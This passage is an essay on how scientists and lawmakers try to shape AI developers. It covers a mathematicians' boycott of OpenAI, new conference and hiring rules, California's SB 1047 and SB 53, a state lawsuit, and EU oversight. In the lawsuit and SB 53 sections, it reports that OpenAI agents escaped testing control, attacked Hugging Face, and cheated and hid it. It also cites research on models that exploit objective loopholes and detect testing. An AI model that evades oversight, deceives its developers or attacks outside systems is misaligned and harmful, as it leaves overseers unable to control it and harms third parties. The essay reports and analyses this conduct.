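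The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), it called the release "a demonstration of power" and complained that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central point. OpenAI had ignored the request to stop testing, although it had followed some of the others.

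A boycott would probably not stop the results. Leech and colleagues estimate that the successful attempts cost between $100 and $1,000 each on average. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, far less than the pay packages that AI companies offer their most sought-after researchers. If one prompt is usually enough, OpenAI needs few mathematicians to produce more results. Its model also weakens mathematicians' bargaining position by making their skill at solving problems less scarce.

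Mathematicians also cannot take back the papers they made freely available, which OpenAI's models were partly trained on, or the public lists of open problems.

Mathematicians could still refuse to explain the results. Lean can check a proof, but OpenAI has asked people to turn its manuscripts into "scientific understanding", and some specialised fields may have only a dozen people who could do that well. If most of them joined a boycott, the work could be delayed. In other fields, OpenAI would need only a few willing experts for each result, and the chance to be among the first to study a famous proof is hard to turn down. OpenAI depends on academics mainly for its reputation among scientists, unlike KAIST, which gave way to a boycott in 2018.

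That reputation matters to OpenAI, which wants scientists to use its products, and the threat of a wider boycott might make the company take a group like AGMAI more seriously. But a boycott that included AGMAI would end the consultation that produced OpenAI's few concessions.

Many mathematicians would rather work with the companies on better terms. Thirty-two people from academia, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives their recommendation of lasting partnerships with industry, which mathematicians would guide. The participants from industry had an interest in this advice, and neither an invited meeting of 32 nor an association of 1,008 volunteers represents the discipline.

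### New rules for mathematicians

Many young mathematicians were worried about their careers even before the October release. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Worried people may have been more likely to respond. Almost all the responses came before 6 October, so the release cannot explain the result, and the same survey a week later might well have found more pessimism.

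Universities and conferences traditionally judge young researchers by the problems they have solved. If a model can solve such problems in an afternoon, a long list of papers is no longer strong evidence of a researcher's ability. Mathematicians can change how they evaluate one another in response, though they cannot make OpenAI stop.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which should discourage people from submitting work they cannot defend. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

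The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions. By November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The limit evidently did not keep the total down, though the total might have been even higher without it. Reviewers will have twice as many papers to judge, and many will presumably be harder to assess because polished writing is no longer a sign that the author understands the subject.

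A group of theory faculty proposed a similar limit for hiring, Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). They urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The limit removes much of the incentive to produce papers in bulk, but it may favour slightly older candidates, who had time to build a record before July 2026, over students who had just begun.

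The Harvard participants also want departments to give more credit for other kinds of scholarly work, because the relative value of each kind is changing quickly. They encourage departments to start changing how they review and hire people now, and their main recommendations include supporting students and early-career mathematicians. They accept that many of the changes may temporarily mean more work for faculty. A committee may need an hour or more with each candidate to find out whether they understand their papers, which is much longer than it takes to count them.

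## From an academic report to a law in California

The mathematicians who advised OpenAI could only ask it to change how it published its results. If a legislature adopts scientists' advice, a company must follow it or risk a penalty. California's governor commissioned such advice in September 2024, and the state enacted SB 53 a year later. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the law firm Jenner & Block calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier AI models.

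### The bill the governor vetoed

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

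AI professors disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and so did Stuart Russell. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li, a Stanford professor, created the image collection that helped start the neural network boom. She argued that developers would stop sharing their models if they were held responsible for what others did with them, and that academic research would suffer. Li also had a commercial interest as a founder of the AI company World Labs. One of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill.

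OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 too. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

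Newsom probably had economic reasons as well. Early in the message he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him and said the bill would have put California's position at "tremendous risk". In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other groups used the same figure against the veto, arguing that it was a setback for the whole world because so many of the companies were in California.

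### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules. He asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead a report on how California should support and govern generative AI, including guardrails against serious risks. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Critics could fairly object that one of the three leaders had opposed the vetoed bill.

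The wider group was more balanced. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, later proposed that NeurIPS should organise scientific consensus on AI policy. Deborah Raji, who had retested the companies' face recognition systems in 2018, also contributed. The 24 reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how far governments should rely on estimates of extreme risk. None of the 24 listed a frontier AI company as an affiliation.

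The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and asked the public for comments through a form. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June, with a section on the criticism they had received and the changes they had made. They also updated the evidence, writing that the case for worrying about biological weapons and loss of control had grown stronger since March.

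### What the group accepted as evidence

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, which Bommasani and colleagues interpreted broadly. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm, so governments could also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. This was a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma, a concept they took from the first *International AI Safety Report*. They also built on that report to summarise AI's capabilities and risks, so the work Bengio led reached lawmakers indirectly.

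Their historical cases were mostly about information. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and oil companies' internal documents described the risks of climate change. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also discussed seat belts, to show that a safety rule doesn't have to spoil a product. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, after opposition from the car industry. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues thought society had only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

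Much of the recent evidence came from the companies. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Google reported that one of its models had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The companies disclosed these results voluntarily and could have stopped doing so, which was a good argument for requiring disclosure by law. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

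Bommasani and colleagues neither supported nor opposed any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify," meaning that companies would publish more about their models and outsiders would check what they published. They argued that thousands of independent researchers would find problems that a company's own testers and contractors would miss. But companies' terms of service often prohibited such research, so the group wanted legal protection for outside evaluators as well as for whistleblowers.

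### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much narrower bill. By the spring, it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The final law compares with the group's advice as follows:

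| What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | A public plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the company must follow, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model | Adopted |
| Publish security practices | The plan must cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft | Adopted, with redactions allowed |
| Explain how rigorous and independent outside tests were | The company must state how far outside evaluators were involved | Weakened |
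| Disclose how developers obtained training data | Nothing; a 2024 law already required a summary of the data | Left to the earlier law |
| Disclose how people use the models and with what effects | Nothing | Dropped |
| Protect independent researchers who test models | Nothing | Dropped |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Adopted, for a limited group |
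| Collect reports of harm from models in use | Reports to the state's emergency agency within 15 days, for the most serious incidents only | Weakened |
| Keep the thresholds up to date | A yearly review by a state department, but only the legislature can change them | Partly adopted |

The law's opening findings name the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. This and the timing of Wiener's amendments are strong evidence that the report shaped the law. But California might have had a law even without the report, since SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the largest companies already published safety plans voluntarily. The academics may have contributed mainly by giving the governor a version he could sign.

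Newsom's stated objections to the first bill apply equally to SB 53, so they do not explain why he signed it. Like the first bill, SB 53 covers only the largest models, with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it takes no more account of where people use them. The main difference is that SB 53 lets companies release any model they like, as long as they publish a plan, follow it and do not mislead people about the risks, so they had much less to lose from it.

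### What the companies lobbied for

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill. In August OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice on AI or a testing agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes a small part of this proposal, allowing the emergency agency to accept a report made under comparable federal rules instead of a separate one for California.

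Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. The company already did most of what the bill required, so the law could help it by preventing competitors from saving money on less careful work. Meta, by contrast, had set up a fund in August to support California candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Trade associations also opposed the bill.

In the most important concession, legislators deleted an audit requirement from SB 53 in September. The July version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Technology companies had fought similar requirements elsewhere as too burdensome, so their opposition probably explains the change. The working group had called outside risk assessment "essential", but its report did not propose a specific audit that Wiener could have defended as the scientists' recommendation.

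### The first year of SB 53

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use. The public cannot read those summaries. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

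A dispute soon showed that compliance can depend on how a company words its plan. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The group argued that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk without adding the safeguards its own plan required. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It interpreted the plan as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Since a company writes its own plan, it can avoid such disputes by promising less, though it has to do so in public.

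The breach of Hugging Face in July exposed a different weakness. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents cheated and hid it, so the incident may have qualified under the second rule, but a lawyer could argue either way. A broader system for reporting harm, like the one the working group described, would have left less room for dispute.

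### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The state's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

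The state alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). They took some 17,600 actions in two and a half days. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations yet.

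The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.
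- **The law on public nuisance** lets officials act against something that endangers a whole community. The state argues that the tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

SB 53 may still become part of the case, since the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to rely on violations of other statutes. But the older laws have advantages for Bonta because they do not require anyone to have been injured and they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides for fines.

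The Unfair Competition Law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled. An order to monitor all tests continuously could matter more than a fine of either size, because it would directly constrain how the company trains its models.

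In the complaint's introduction, the state makes little use of scientific findings. It relies on the incidents, OpenAI's statements and policies, and a warning from current and former OpenAI employees of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". This is understandable, since a company can dispute a professor's opinion more easily than its own admissions. The state also uses OpenAI's voluntary safety policy as evidence against it, alleging, according to Headwaters Wire, that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

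Scientists could become more important if the case goes to trial. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI may deny that. Thirteen months before the breach, in a report California had commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues described models that exploited loopholes in their objectives and could often tell when someone was testing them. The researchers thought the effects were harmless at the time but might foreshadow future harm. California could use the report to argue that OpenAI had been warned.

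### The European Union's scientific panel

SB 53 gave the working group no role in enforcing the law. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives scientists a permanent one. It provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may not work for AI developers, to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. The procedure is as follows:

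1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or that it meets the Act's criteria for a model with "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties.
2. It sends the AI Office an alert that sets out the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission informs a board of representatives of the member states and decides whether to investigate. It can demand documents from the company and test the model, with independent experts if it wishes.
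4. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scientists cannot punish anyone, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert. Still, no other scientific body discussed so far can formally start a process that could end with a model's removal from a large market. The UN's panel, for instance, can only publish its findings.

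No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. The panel may still have sent one, since the article of the Act that creates alerts does not require anyone to publish them. The threat of an alert might also influence a company even if the panel never sends one, but there is no public evidence of this either.

The panel could be less useful because companies hold most of the evidence it needs to raise a reasoned suspicion about a model. It can ask the Commission to request information for it, but it has to know what to ask for. The Act's scope could also limit the panel, because the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in training and testing, so it is less clear how an alert would have worked for them.

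### Moves to require outside audits

By the autumn of 2026 the companies were less hostile to audits than a year earlier. Curi reported late support for a California audit bill, but that support did not oblige OpenAI to hire an auditor.

In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio chaired one of their working groups. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how they do so.

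The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled, which makes it easier to choose lenient auditors.

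Companies are not legally required to keep a promise just because they made it at the White House. But a company that falsely told the public it had a rigorous independent audit could face a claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. Bonta's lawsuit may therefore give companies a reason to take the accord seriously, or to describe their audits more vaguely.
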